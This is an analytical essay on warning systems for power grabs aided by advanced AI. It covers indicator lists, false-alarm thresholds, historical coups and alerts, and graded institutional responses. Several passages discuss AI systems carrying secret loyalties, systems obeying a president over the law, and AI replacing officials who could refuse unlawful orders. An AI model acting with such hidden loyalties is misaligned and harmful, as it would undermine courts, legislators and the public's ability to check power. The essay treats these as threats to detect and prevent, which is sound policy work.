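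Dentith and Keeley disagree less in practice than they seem to. An analyst can take a specific suspicion seriously, as Dentith recommends, while keeping a list of everyone who would have to be lying if it were true. If the list keeps growing without direct evidence against the people on it, the analyst should judge the suspicion less likely.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection against adding indicators after the fact is to fix and date the list before looking at any suspect. Analysts will sometimes think of a good indicator later. They should be able to add it, but only observations made after they add it should count as matches, which excludes the fact that inspired it.

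The people who apply the list of indicators should not know whom they are assessing, and they should apply it to many actors who are probably innocent. Suppose a monitor suspects one AI company and has a fixed list of twelve indicators. A clerk prepares 40 files: one on the suspect and 39 on rival companies, allies of the monitor's funders, and the same companies in earlier, uneventful years. The clerk removes names, dates and political parties, and two people score each file separately.

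The suspect matches six indicators, but the scorers find that 14 of the other 39 files also match at least six. About 36% of probably innocent cases therefore look at least as suspicious. Even if every plotter scored that high, the likelihood ratio would be at most 2.8 (1 / 0.36), which would raise a 1% estimate that the suspect is plotting to at most 2.7%.

The monitor had decided in advance to drop any indicator that appeared in more than a quarter of the comparison files. Five remain, and the suspect matches two of them. Only three of the 39 other files match two or more, so the ratio could now be as high as 13. However, the monitor chose these five indicators partly because they were rare in these files, so they may look more diagnostic than they are. In a new set of 40 files, five files match two or more indicators, which makes the ratio at most 8 and the estimate at most 7.5%. These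 limits are uncertain too, because with only 40 files, the true rate of such matches among innocent cases could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 26%.

This test is limited because the scorers may recognise a well-known company from its disputes with the government, and a few of the comparison cases may not be innocent. It also measures only false alarms, so a list that never matches anyone would pass. The monitor therefore still needs to try the list on past self-coups.

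Applying the list to both rivals and allies is also useful after the scoring. A president's supporters who think an emergency order is harmless can ask whether they would think so if the other party's president had signed it, and her opponents can ask whether they would object if their own candidate had. If the answer depends on who signed the order, the indicator is probably measuring political loyalty.

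Every indicator should also come with a sign that would count against the suspicion. The Soviets could have used one during the Able Archer exercise, which Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of, partly to signal that it was only a rehearsal. If the Soviet list had included "senior leaders keep to their normal schedules" as evidence against an attack, observers would have had a reason to report their absence from the exercise. Observers should also be able to say whether they believe an alarming report, and should not be penalized for reporting that nothing has changed.

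Finally, monitors need rules for retiring indicators, because an organisation that has trained people to look for something rarely decides to stop. A monitor might retire an indicator if it matches more than 30% of innocent cases in two consecutive yearly reviews, or if the technology it describes is no longer in use. The rule should apply automatically, and the monitor should publish each removal with the reason. The KGB seems to have had no such rule for RYAN. In September 1987 it was still sending its allies reports on signs of a sudden nuclear missile attack, and one of these reports described NATO's plans to eliminate missiles.

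## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

A fixed list and a set of innocent comparison cases will reduce false alarms, but a monitor that never raises one is probably missing real threats. Each decision about whether to warn has four possible outcomes. The table adapts one that US weather forecasters use, described in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019).

| | Someone is preparing a power grab | Nobody is preparing one |
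|---|---|---|
| The monitor warns | Hit | False alarm |
| The monitor stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Signal detection theory explains how false alarms and missed plots are connected. Suppose a monitor scores every case by how suspicious it looks and warns about those above a threshold. Plotters score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some innocent executives look suspicious and some plotters hide their preparations well. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more plots.

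The next table shows this for 1,000 cases, of which 10 are plots. Scores for innocent cases follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for plots follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but an average of 2.

| Monitor warns above a score of | Plots detected | Plots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 495 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 157 |
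| 2 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1 |

The monitor can reduce both errors only by getting better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart. If plotters scored 3 on average instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would detect 8.4 plots with 23 false alarms. With the weaker evidence, detecting that many plots produced 157 false alarms. Settling whether a monitor is too sensitive or not sensitive enough helps place the threshold but doesn't improve the evidence.

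### Deriving the threshold

Doctors make a similar decision when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value.

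The same calculation works for warnings. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the net loss avoided by acting when the threat is real. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which shows that only the ratio of L to C matters. Analysts can measure both in money, lives or any other unit, as long as they use the same one.

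L is smaller than the total harm of a power grab, because a response has downsides and may not work. If a power grab would do 102 units of harm, and a response has downsides equal to 1 unit of harm and succeeds half the time, L is 50 (0.5 × 102 − 1).

In the example with 1,000 cases, the total loss from false alarms and misses is 236 units at a threshold score of 1 and 273 at a threshold of 2. The lowest total, about 217, comes from a threshold of about 1.3, the score at which the probability of a plot reaches 2%.

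If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting should be a probability of about 2%, even though up to 98% of the warnings just above it would be false. A single indicator with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a starting estimate of 1% to 9%, well above the threshold, but raises a starting estimate of 0.1% only to 1%, which is below it.

People will disagree about the inputs. A president's supporters might think that blocking her AI programme needlessly would do 10 units of harm, while her opponents put the harm at 0.5. If both accept that L is 50, the supporters should want to act at 17% and the opponents at 1%. They could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to raise the alarm. C and L are easier to settle before there is a suspect, when neither side knows whose president the threshold will affect.

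### When the possible loss is enormous

Some people consider permanent rule by a tiny group one of the worst things that could happen, so they might set L at a million times C. The threshold would then be about one in a million. If the starting estimate for a particular company is 0.1%, it is a thousand times the threshold before anyone has observed anything. The monitor would have to raise the alarm about every large AI company and every head of government, and hardly any audit could lower the estimate enough to end the alarm. It would give nobody any information because it would almost always be on.

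The calculation goes wrong because it treats each alarm as the only one. Some costs recur with every alarm. Calcalist reports that Israeli defence officials complain that each new alert over Iran forces them into expensive emergency preparations they effectively have no money for. False alarms can also make later warnings less effective, and this cost grows with L.

For example, each false alarm might make officials one percentage point less likely to respond to a later warning about a real plot. If there is a 10% chance of such a plot, the lost credibility adds 0.1% of L (0.01 × 0.1) to C. When L is a million, that is 1,000 units, so C rises from 1 to 1,001 and the threshold rises from one in a million to about 0.1%. A larger L would hardly change the threshold, because C would grow almost in proportion.

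The same thing happens if the response could cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose that emergency measures would always stop a real plot, but have a 5% chance of leading to a power grab by whoever controls them. On average, acting on a false alarm causes 5% of the harm of a power grab, and acting on a real threat prevents 95% of it. The threshold for acting is therefore a 5% probability that the plot is real, however harmful a power grab would be.

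### The Blue-White alert

The standard example of an expensive false alarm is Israel's in 1973. In the spring, Israel received intelligence, including a warning from its agent Ashraf Marwan, that Egypt would attack around the middle of May. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, thought this very unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less confident, and the army began an alert called Blue-White. The army formed new units earlier than planned, strengthened its defences and updated its war plans. No attack came, and the alert ended in August.

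Published estimates of the mobilisation's cost range from about $10 million to several times that, and accounts differ on how much of its reserves the army called up. In his memoirs, the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat writes that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, explained why he had not mobilised earlier in October. Dayan said Sadat had made him mobilise twice, at a cost of $10 million each time, so the third time he did not think Sadat was serious. Sadat had an obvious interest in telling this story, though, because it shows him fooling Dayan.

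The alert probably affected later decisions. Zeira had been right when Elazar and others were worried, so he had more authority the next time they disagreed. But he already believed in the Concept before the alert, and that belief would have led him to expect no war in October anyway. The alert also left the army better prepared, so the money was not all wasted.

Elazar also responded to the danger in October. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) argues that he had a clear approach to managing risk, and notes that he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line the day before the attack. Israel didn't start calling up its reserves until about five hours after Marwan's final warning arrived, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. Elazar and Dayan spent part of that time disagreeing about how many reservists they needed. They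 might have disagreed even without an earlier false alarm, since mobilising a large part of the workforce is always expensive.

The spring warning may not have been wrong. Sadat said in one account that he had never intended to attack in May, and in another that he had planned to attack then but postponed it. If he did postpone the attack, Marwan may have reported a real plan that later changed.

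The uncertainty about the cost of a needless mobilisation matters less than it seems. If mobilising before a real attack would have saved Israel $1 billion, the probability of war needed to justify mobilising is 1% if a needless mobilisation costs $10 million, and about 5% if it costs $50 million. Military Intelligence described the probability of war in October as "low", which could mean above or below either threshold. The leaders needed a numerical estimate, and they needed to have already decided what probability would justify mobilising.

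### Do people stop responding?

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants that they would receive a strong electric shock at a particular time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear, as measured by heart rate and skin conductivity. The drop was larger when the new threat resembled the cancelled one, and when he had presented the first shock as very likely. Explaining why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility.

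Some of the experiments also let participants protect themselves during a three-minute warning with several stages. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. This is a reason to distinguish fear from action, because a person who feels less afraid may still take a precaution that is quick and easy.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more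 false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Lim and colleagues got a different result when they surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the actual share in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings notice more of them, both false and correct. The survey relied on people's own reports, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter's statistical model does not capture.

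People's beliefs about false alarms may matter more than the actual number of them. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* describes a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, but respondents' beliefs were unrelated to the actual false alarm rate.

A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave British participants 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection from extreme weather. One group received accurate forecasts, with false alarms in 14% of seasons, and another received forecasts with false alarms in about 47%. The group with more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning,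 but this cry-wolf effect was fairly small. The probability stated in the forecast affected what people paid much more.

Repeated warnings can also lose their effect without being false. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. They estimate that people's responses prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties. But as the war went on, people moved less after each alert, particularly where they had spent a long time under alerts, and false alarms did not explain the decline. Had people kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided another 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months.

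None of these studies involved warnings about political power. A power monitor might issue a few warnings a year to judges, legislators and journalists, who have time to read the evidence, so it only loosely resembles a tornado siren. The results still support some simple precautions. The monitor should state a probability in each warning, keep warnings rare, and explain any that turn out to be wrong. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023) reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. This conflicts with Breznitz's result, but his participants were waiting for an electric shock, while Mackie summarises research on real hazards.

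The monitor may also find it hard to count its own false alarms. In *Crying Wolf* (2011), Mackie retells the fable with a real wolf that runs away each time because the villagers are so noisy. They never see it, so they decide the boy is lying. In the same way, a president might drop a plan to seize power after a public warning and then deny that the plan existed. Critics would count the warning as false, and the monitor could not easily prove otherwise. But the monitor should not count every quiet year as a success, because a year with no plot would be just as quiet.

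### Alarms that concentrate power

Unlike a tornado warning, a warning about a power grab can make the power grab more likely, whether the warning is true or false.

An accusation of plotting to seize power helps the suspect's rivals, whatever the accuser intends. If a monitor wrongly accuses a president a month before an election, it may change who governs. Her supporters will then have good reason to distrust the monitor's next warning, including one about her opponent. This loss of credibility matters most within the president's own party, which is often best placed to restrain her.

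A warning can also make a suspect act sooner. Someone still undecided might think that investigators will soon remove the opportunity, or that losing office now means prison. An early attempt may help the defenders if the suspect is unprepared, but it gives them less time to respond. An innocent leader who expects a false accusation might take precautions that look like preparations to seize power, such as replacing officials she does not trust.

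The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey shows how plotters can react to discovery and how a government can use a real plot. On the afternoon of 15 July, an officer told the intelligence service about a planned operation. The plotters had intended to begin at about three the next morning, but started that evening because they feared the authorities had discovered them. Many people were still awake, which probably made it easier for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to call crowds into the streets. The attempt failed within a day, after more than 200 people had died.

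Erdoğan called the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey "a gift from God" because, he said, it gave him a reason to cleanse the army. The day after the attempt began, the authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, most of whom could hardly have taken part in a military operation. The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July and kept it for two years. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including teachers and academics. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the post of prime minister and gave its powers to the president.

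Erdoğan had wanted a stronger presidency for years and might have got one even without the coup attempt. The attempt was a serious danger, so the government had to remove officers who had taken part. But the purge went far beyond them and removed many of the people who could have checked the president. In the formula, the response made L smaller even though the alarm was correct, because part of the loss avoided came back in another form.

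A government with advanced AI might not need other people to replace those it dismissed. After a failed plot, a president could say that human officers had proved disloyal and that AI systems would be safer. The public might well approve, but ministries and the army would lose people who could refuse an unlawful order. That loss is one of the twelve indicators.

An alarm can also lead a government to centralise control of AI. If a monitor warns that one company's internal models are far ahead of everyone else's, officials could respond by taking over the company, merging it with its rivals or limiting who can use the models. Any of these might stop the company's chief executive from seizing power, but it would also give the head of government exclusive or near-exclusive access to the best AI. In nonplus's estimates, routes to seizing power that involve a head of government are more likely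 than routes that involve only a company leader, so this response could increase the total risk even if the warning about the company was right.

A simple precaution is to check the proposed response against the list of indicators. An emergency order that puts a company's models under the president's sole control would match the indicator for fewer people having access, and possibly the one for oversight bodies losing their powers. An order that gives a court, a legislative committee and several independent testers access to the same models would match neither. If a response matches several indicators, its proposers should have to show why it is less dangerous than the threat.

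### Cheap and reversible first steps

The formula gives a separate threshold for each possible response, so a monitor has options between silence and a public accusation. In medicine, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the first threshold, investigates further between the two, and starts treatment without more tests above the second.

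The table applies this idea to a contract that seems to require an AI system to obey the president over the courts. The values of C and L are invented. The last column shows the probability at which each step becomes better than the one above it, assuming only one of the two can be taken.

| Step | C | L | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous step above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
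| Ask the supplier to explain the clause | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% | – |
| Have independent testers examine the system | 0.1 | 15 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Pause deployment for 30 days | 1 | 50 | 2% | 2.5% |
| Put the supplier under state control | 20 | 60 | 25% | 66% |

Steps that take little effort and do little harm if the alarm is false can be triggered much earlier. If the starting estimate is 1%, that is enough to justify asking about the clause and testing the system, even without specific evidence of a plot. This is a reason to run such checks routinely on every supplier. Routine checks also imply no accusation and give a plotter no particular reason to hurry.

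The threshold for drastic steps is higher when milder ones are available. Compared with doing nothing, state control looks worthwhile at a probability of 25%. Compared with a 30-day pause, it adds only 10 units of protection for 19 units of extra cost, so the probability has to reach 66%. Even two independent indicators with likelihood ratios of 10 each would raise a 1% estimate only to 50%, which is still below that threshold. An argument for emergency powers that compares them only with inaction therefore omits the most important comparison, which is with milder steps.

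A response to a false alarm does less harm if people can undo it. If the suspicion was wrong, a pause that ends automatically after 30 days does much less harm than a permanent ban, and anyone who wants to extend the pause has to make a new case. This protection is weaker if the same official can renew the measure indefinitely. Giving the decision to a court or legislature helps only if that body is willing to refuse. Turkey's parliament had to approve every extension of the state of emergency, and it approved all seven. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. If testers copy a company's most capable model, for example, the company can't be sure of getting every copy back.

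People may treat small precautions as sufficient. Elazar's alert for the regular army on 5 October was a reasonable first step, but Israel's war plan depended on the reserves. A monitor with several warning levels, like those the Institute for Security and Technology proposes for loss of control, could set a probability for each level and a date for reviewing it. For example, if testers have not gained access to the president's system within two weeks, the monitor would have to decide again whether to recommend a pause, and publish its reasons if it chose to wait.

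## Who should give the warning and who should act on it

An intelligence service normally takes its warnings to the head of government, who wants to survive an attack and commands the forces that can stop it. If the head of government is the suspect, she learns from the warning what the investigators know and can dismiss them or hide the evidence. She also decides whether anyone responds. A company's safety staff have the same problem if they report to the chief executive they suspect.

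A suspect who hears about a leak may act sooner. According to The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024), South Korea's defence minister told people around him that information seemed to be leaking, which may have brought forward the declaration of martial law. The suspect should therefore not learn of a warning before the people who can respond to it.

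A recent American case shows how a complaint can get stuck with the people it concerns. In May 2025 a whistleblower alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. A second allegation concerned her office's lawyers. Newsday (2026) reports that the inspector general at the time found the first allegation not credible and could not assess the second. The law still entitled the whistleblower to take the complaint to eight senior members of Congress, but they received it only in February 2026. Gabbard's office blamed a long legal review and a government shutdown. According to a letter from two senior Democrats, published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), Gabbard had given another reason, that her acting general counsel never told her she had to provide security guidance.

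The allegations may have been baseless, but a well-founded complaint would have been handled the same way. A safer rule would send every such complaint to legislators of both parties after a fixed period, such as 14 days, whether or not its subject has finished reviewing it.

### Possible homes for a warning body

The table gives a judgement of eight places that could house a monitor of AI and power.

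| Home | Access | Independence | Ease of capture | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Secret sources, but legal limits at home | Low | Easy: the leader appoints its head | Head of government |
| AI security institute | Advanced models, if developers cooperate or the law requires it | Low to moderate | Easy: a minister can change its task | Ministers and developers |
| Legislature's office | Secret documents and sworn testimony | Good if opposing parties share control | Moderate: a loyal majority can close it | Legislators of all parties |
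| Inspectors general | Very good within their own agency | Moderate | Fairly easy: dismissals and vacancies | Agency heads and legislators |
| Company board | Potentially everything in the company | Low if the chief executive chooses the directors | Easy: executives control what it sees | Executives and investors |
| Independent research group | Public records and volunteers | Good, apart from its funders | Moderate: lawsuits or loss of funding | The public and legislators |
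| Press | Public records and leaks | Good if owners differ | Moderate: purchase or prosecution | The public |
| International body | What governments choose to share | Good towards small states, weak towards large ones | Moderate: powerful members can withhold money | Other governments |

An intelligence service has the most experience of warning, but its analysts depend on the leader for their jobs. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, fired the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the government. A week earlier, a council memo had been released that contradicted the administration's grounds for deporting Venezuelan immigrants. PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025) reports that her office said she fired them because they opposed the president. The Philadelphia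 Inquirer (2026) reports that her office's staff had fallen from just over 2,000 to 1,300 by June 2026. Governments also cut staff for ordinary reasons, but analysts who saw this would probably hesitate to write that the president was preparing a self-coup.

Inspectors general have some legal protection, but it may not keep them in their posts. In 2025 a federal judge found that President Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general without notifying Congress and giving reasons. According to CBS News, she declined to reinstate the eight who had sued and noted that he could remove them again after 30 days by following the procedure. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* reports that most of the posts he emptied that January were still vacant more than eight months later.

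The administration's supporters see bias on the other side. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accuses an earlier inspector general of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses when he judged a complaint credible and urgent. If each party can plausibly suspect the other's watchdog of bias, both parties need to choose the monitor's leaders.

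An AI security institute can test models better than most alternative bodies, but it usually belongs to a government department. A legislature could borrow the institute's testers without asking the institute to accuse its own minister.

Forethought recommends strong, independent company boards, but formal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that cannot explain its reasons to staff and investors may be unable to enforce its decision.

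Journalists can sometimes get a stalled warning released. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* argues that a series of front-page articles forced the release of the complaint about Gabbard, although her office denies having withheld it. An international body could organise outside pressure. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh, a political scientist, describes how donors began to cut off aid to countries after coups, and regional organisations began to suspend their seats. These measures would put little pressure on a government that led the world in AI and needed no aid.

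The most promising arrangement is probably a small legislative office jointly controlled by opposing parties, alongside a research group that publishes its own assessments. The office could read secret contracts, and the group could continue if a loyal majority closed the office. Both would need people inside the government to talk to them. Torti (*You may be the key to oversight*, 2026) argues that congressional oversight depends on civil servants and that members of Congress have to rebuild trust with potential whistleblowers.

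### Why warnings go unheeded

Even a well-placed monitor may fail to persuade anyone. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues that research on conflict prevention puts too much weight on leaders' political will and too little on the quality of the warnings. It calls on researchers to distinguish signs and indications from actual warnings. For example, *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) reports that the supposed early warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda often lacked detail or credibility, or did not amount to warnings at all, although many writers say that there were plenty of good ones.

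Senior officials constantly receive warnings, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for what the warner stands to gain. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, found that the most effective warners tend to have a good record and the decision-maker's personal trust. They also understand the decision-maker's priorities, share the decision-maker's broad political outlook and accept some risk to their own careers. One of the most successful warnings in the research described the humanitarian suffering in a conflict and explained how the conflict might lose the leader votes among evangelical Christians.

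The South Korean lawmaker Kim Min-seok warned of martial law, but his warning was easy to dismiss because he belonged to the opposition. Two days after the declaration proved him right, Kim said he was "100 percent certain" that a second one would follow (The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024)), but it never did. A monitor that gave a probability of 30% would have lost much less credibility.

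It is hard for a monitor to share the decision-maker's outlook and remain independent, but it could have members of both parties sign its warnings. It most needs to persuade people in the leader's own party. South Korea's National Assembly needed 200 votes to impeach President Yoon. *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) reports that the motion got 204, including 12 from his party. It would have failed if five of those 12 had voted against it.

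Meyer also advises warners to include an action the recipient can take immediately, and preferably several to choose from. For example, a warning to a legislator that the president may be concentrating power is easier to act on if it also suggests asking the ministry for clause 14 of a specific contract by Friday.

Too many warnings can exceed governments' capacity to act and lead to over-reaction or paralysis. Meyer suggests that one cause of both over- and under-reaction is an organisation that looks for only one kind of threat, as a power monitor would. Such a monitor might, for example, recommend sharing a dangerous model with more testers without considering that somebody could steal it. A monitor also has to publish reassuring evidence as promptly as alarming evidence. In 2009, the World Health Organization correctly predicted how swine flu would spread, but was slow to recognise and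 announce that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, so many countries over-reacted.

### Helping people refuse together

A public warning can also help people work together to resist a plot they already suspect. In *Seizing Power*, Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Plotters who announce that they have already won are trying to create what Singh, in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, calls "self-fulfilling expectations."

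Suppose 100 officials receive an order that all of them think is unlawful. Each will refuse if she expects at least 30 others to refuse, because the minister can't easily dismiss that many. With the same opinion of the order, they will all refuse if they expect one another to refuse, and all obey if they expect one another to obey.

A public statement from a source all the officials trust could change those expectations, but a confidential memo to each official might not, because none of them would know whether the others had read it. Singh calls this awareness of what others know common knowledge, and thinks social media are less good at creating it because they spread information privately. His example of a successful public signal is from Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and opposed a coup. Singh thinks the broadcast defeated the coup.

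Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of Singh's theory but objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases are from Ghana. He also thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters broadcast a victory statement, but crowds and every major opposition party resisted them. In Japan in 1936, the army considered the emperor divine, so rebels who had occupied parts of Tokyo lost their support once he ordered the army to put them down.

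The signals in Spain and Japan came from monarchs whom soldiers already respected. A research group has no such authority, so it might do more good by giving its evidence to people who have it, such as a chief justice or former presidents of both parties. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as a contest among elites in which arms, command and closeness to power matter, and greater numbers of people add nothing. If that is right, it is more important for a warning to reach the officers near the capital than to reach a crowd.

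The government can send signals too. *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2007) presents a model in which a regime can improve its chances of survival through propaganda even when citizens are perfectly rational. A monitor should therefore earn trust before a crisis and publish evidence that others can check. It should also ask for something narrow, such as refusing one specified order until a court has ruled. A false alarm coordinates people just as well as a true one, so a general call to disobey could bring down an innocent government.

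All of this depends on people who can refuse. Longview Philanthropy uses the term "coalition substitution" for replacing the soldiers, officials and judges whose cooperation a power-seeker used to need. In the example, AI could take over 69 of the 100 posts and the remaining 31 officials could still refuse together. If it took over a 70th, each remaining official would have only 29 colleagues, one fewer than they need, so none would refuse, however good the warning. In practice, officials might lose the ability to refuse sooner, because a minister with capable AI could more easily dismiss 31 people.

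During South Korea's night of martial law, An Gwi-ryeong, a spokesperson for the main opposition party, grabbed the muzzle of a soldier's rifle and shouted, "Are you not ashamed?" A robot loyal only to the president could not be shamed into refusing orders. A warning meant to help people refuse therefore has to come before AI replaces them, which may be years before anyone attempts to seize power.

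### A graded response

The table shows a possible sequence of responses to a suspicion that a government's AI system obeys the president over the law. The periods are illustrative. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before.

| Level | Evidence | Who decides | Reversible action | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One indicator with a believable innocent explanation | A small group of legislators from any party | Written questions and requests for documents | After 30 days |
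| 2 | Officials refuse to answer, or a second indicator appears with a different cause | A committee in which no party has a majority | Independent testers get temporary access to the system | After 60 days |
| 3 | Tests show that the system puts the president above the law, or officials keep the testers out without good reason | A judge, at the committee's request | A pause on new deployments | After 30 days, unless a different judge renews it |
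| 4 | The system carries out an unlawful order, or officials ignore the pause | A panel of senior judges | Staff take over the system's work | After 14 days, unless the legislature extends it |
| 5 | The president defies the courts or uses force against the legislature | The legislature, by the majority the constitution requires | Suspension from office until a court rules | When the court rules, within six months |

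The letter about Gabbard's case resembles level 1. Lawmakers had asked for an intelligence report, and her office refused, citing executive privilege, which protects a president's confidential discussions with advisers. The two Democrats asked whether the president had claimed the privilege, when, and on what basis. These are good questions because the answers can be checked. But the letter set no deadline and named no next step, so the recipient could simply wait. Under the graded response, the committee could consider level 2 if the recipient waited more than 30 days.

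The early levels should be easy for a minority to trigger, because a majority loyal to the president might never make a request. To prevent abuse, each group of legislators could be limited to a fixed number of requests a year. The later levels do more harm if the suspicion is wrong, so they need support from both parties or from a court. Level 4 also works only if enough staff still know how to do the work, which a ministry could check with a yearly drill.

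Suppliers could also have a role. Longview wants AI companies to work out "red-lines" for what they provide to governments, with publicly visible triggers. A company might commit to withholding upgrades if a court finds that a ministry used its system unlawfully. The trigger should be the court's ruling rather than the company's own opinion, which would give a private firm power over an elected government.

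Proctor distinguishes between warnings that inform strategy and planning, preventive action, and immediate, tactical decisions. The first four levels suit preventive action. A response that takes months can't stop an overnight coup, so legislators need an emergency procedure that lets them go directly to the last level when an attempt is sudden.

In South Korea, the most severe and least reversible decisions about President Yoon's declaration of martial law came last, after judges had examined the evidence. The National Assembly voted to end martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Its impeachment vote on 14 December 2024 suspended Yoon, but the Constitutional Court could still have reinstated him. The court removed him permanently in April 2025. In February 2026 another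 court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection, and both sides appealed.

### The case for putting prevention first

South Korea's legislators ended martial law even though hardly anyone had believed the warning. The constitution already let them end it by a vote, and enough of them knew the procedure to carry it out with soldiers in the building. Most of Forethought's recommendations would also work without a warning. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and divide the development process among several teams so that no single team could insert a secret loyalty. Governments would ensure that no one person directs enough military AI to seize power. Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, while AI that gives strategic advice would be available much more widely, including to every political party.

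These measures apply equally to innocent leaders, so they don't require anyone to identify or accuse a plotter, and they create few false alarms. Forethought also argues that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Prevention might keep such a leader from ever making the preparations that warning is meant to detect.

A warning also has to succeed at every step. Suppose a monitor detects half of all plots and persuades the right people to act on half of those, and they stop half of the plots they act against. Warning would then prevent 12.5% of plots. A safeguard that removed the opportunity for 20% of plots would prevent more, and the two together would prevent 30% if they worked independently. These numbers are invented, but the example is some reason to fund prevention first wherever a workable safeguard exists.

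Prevention also has weaknesses. Forethought acknowledges that strict rules could make AI much less productive, which would give leaders a respectable reason to drop them, and that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Safeguards also work best against routes to power that someone has anticipated. But they are easier to agree on now, while no leader knows whether they will restrain her or her rivals.

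Adopting safeguards would also make warning easier. At present, a company that does not let outsiders audit its models for secret loyalties is hardly suspicious, because few laws require such audits. If every leading developer allowed them, an innocent company would seldom have a reason to stop, so stopping would be a much stronger warning sign.
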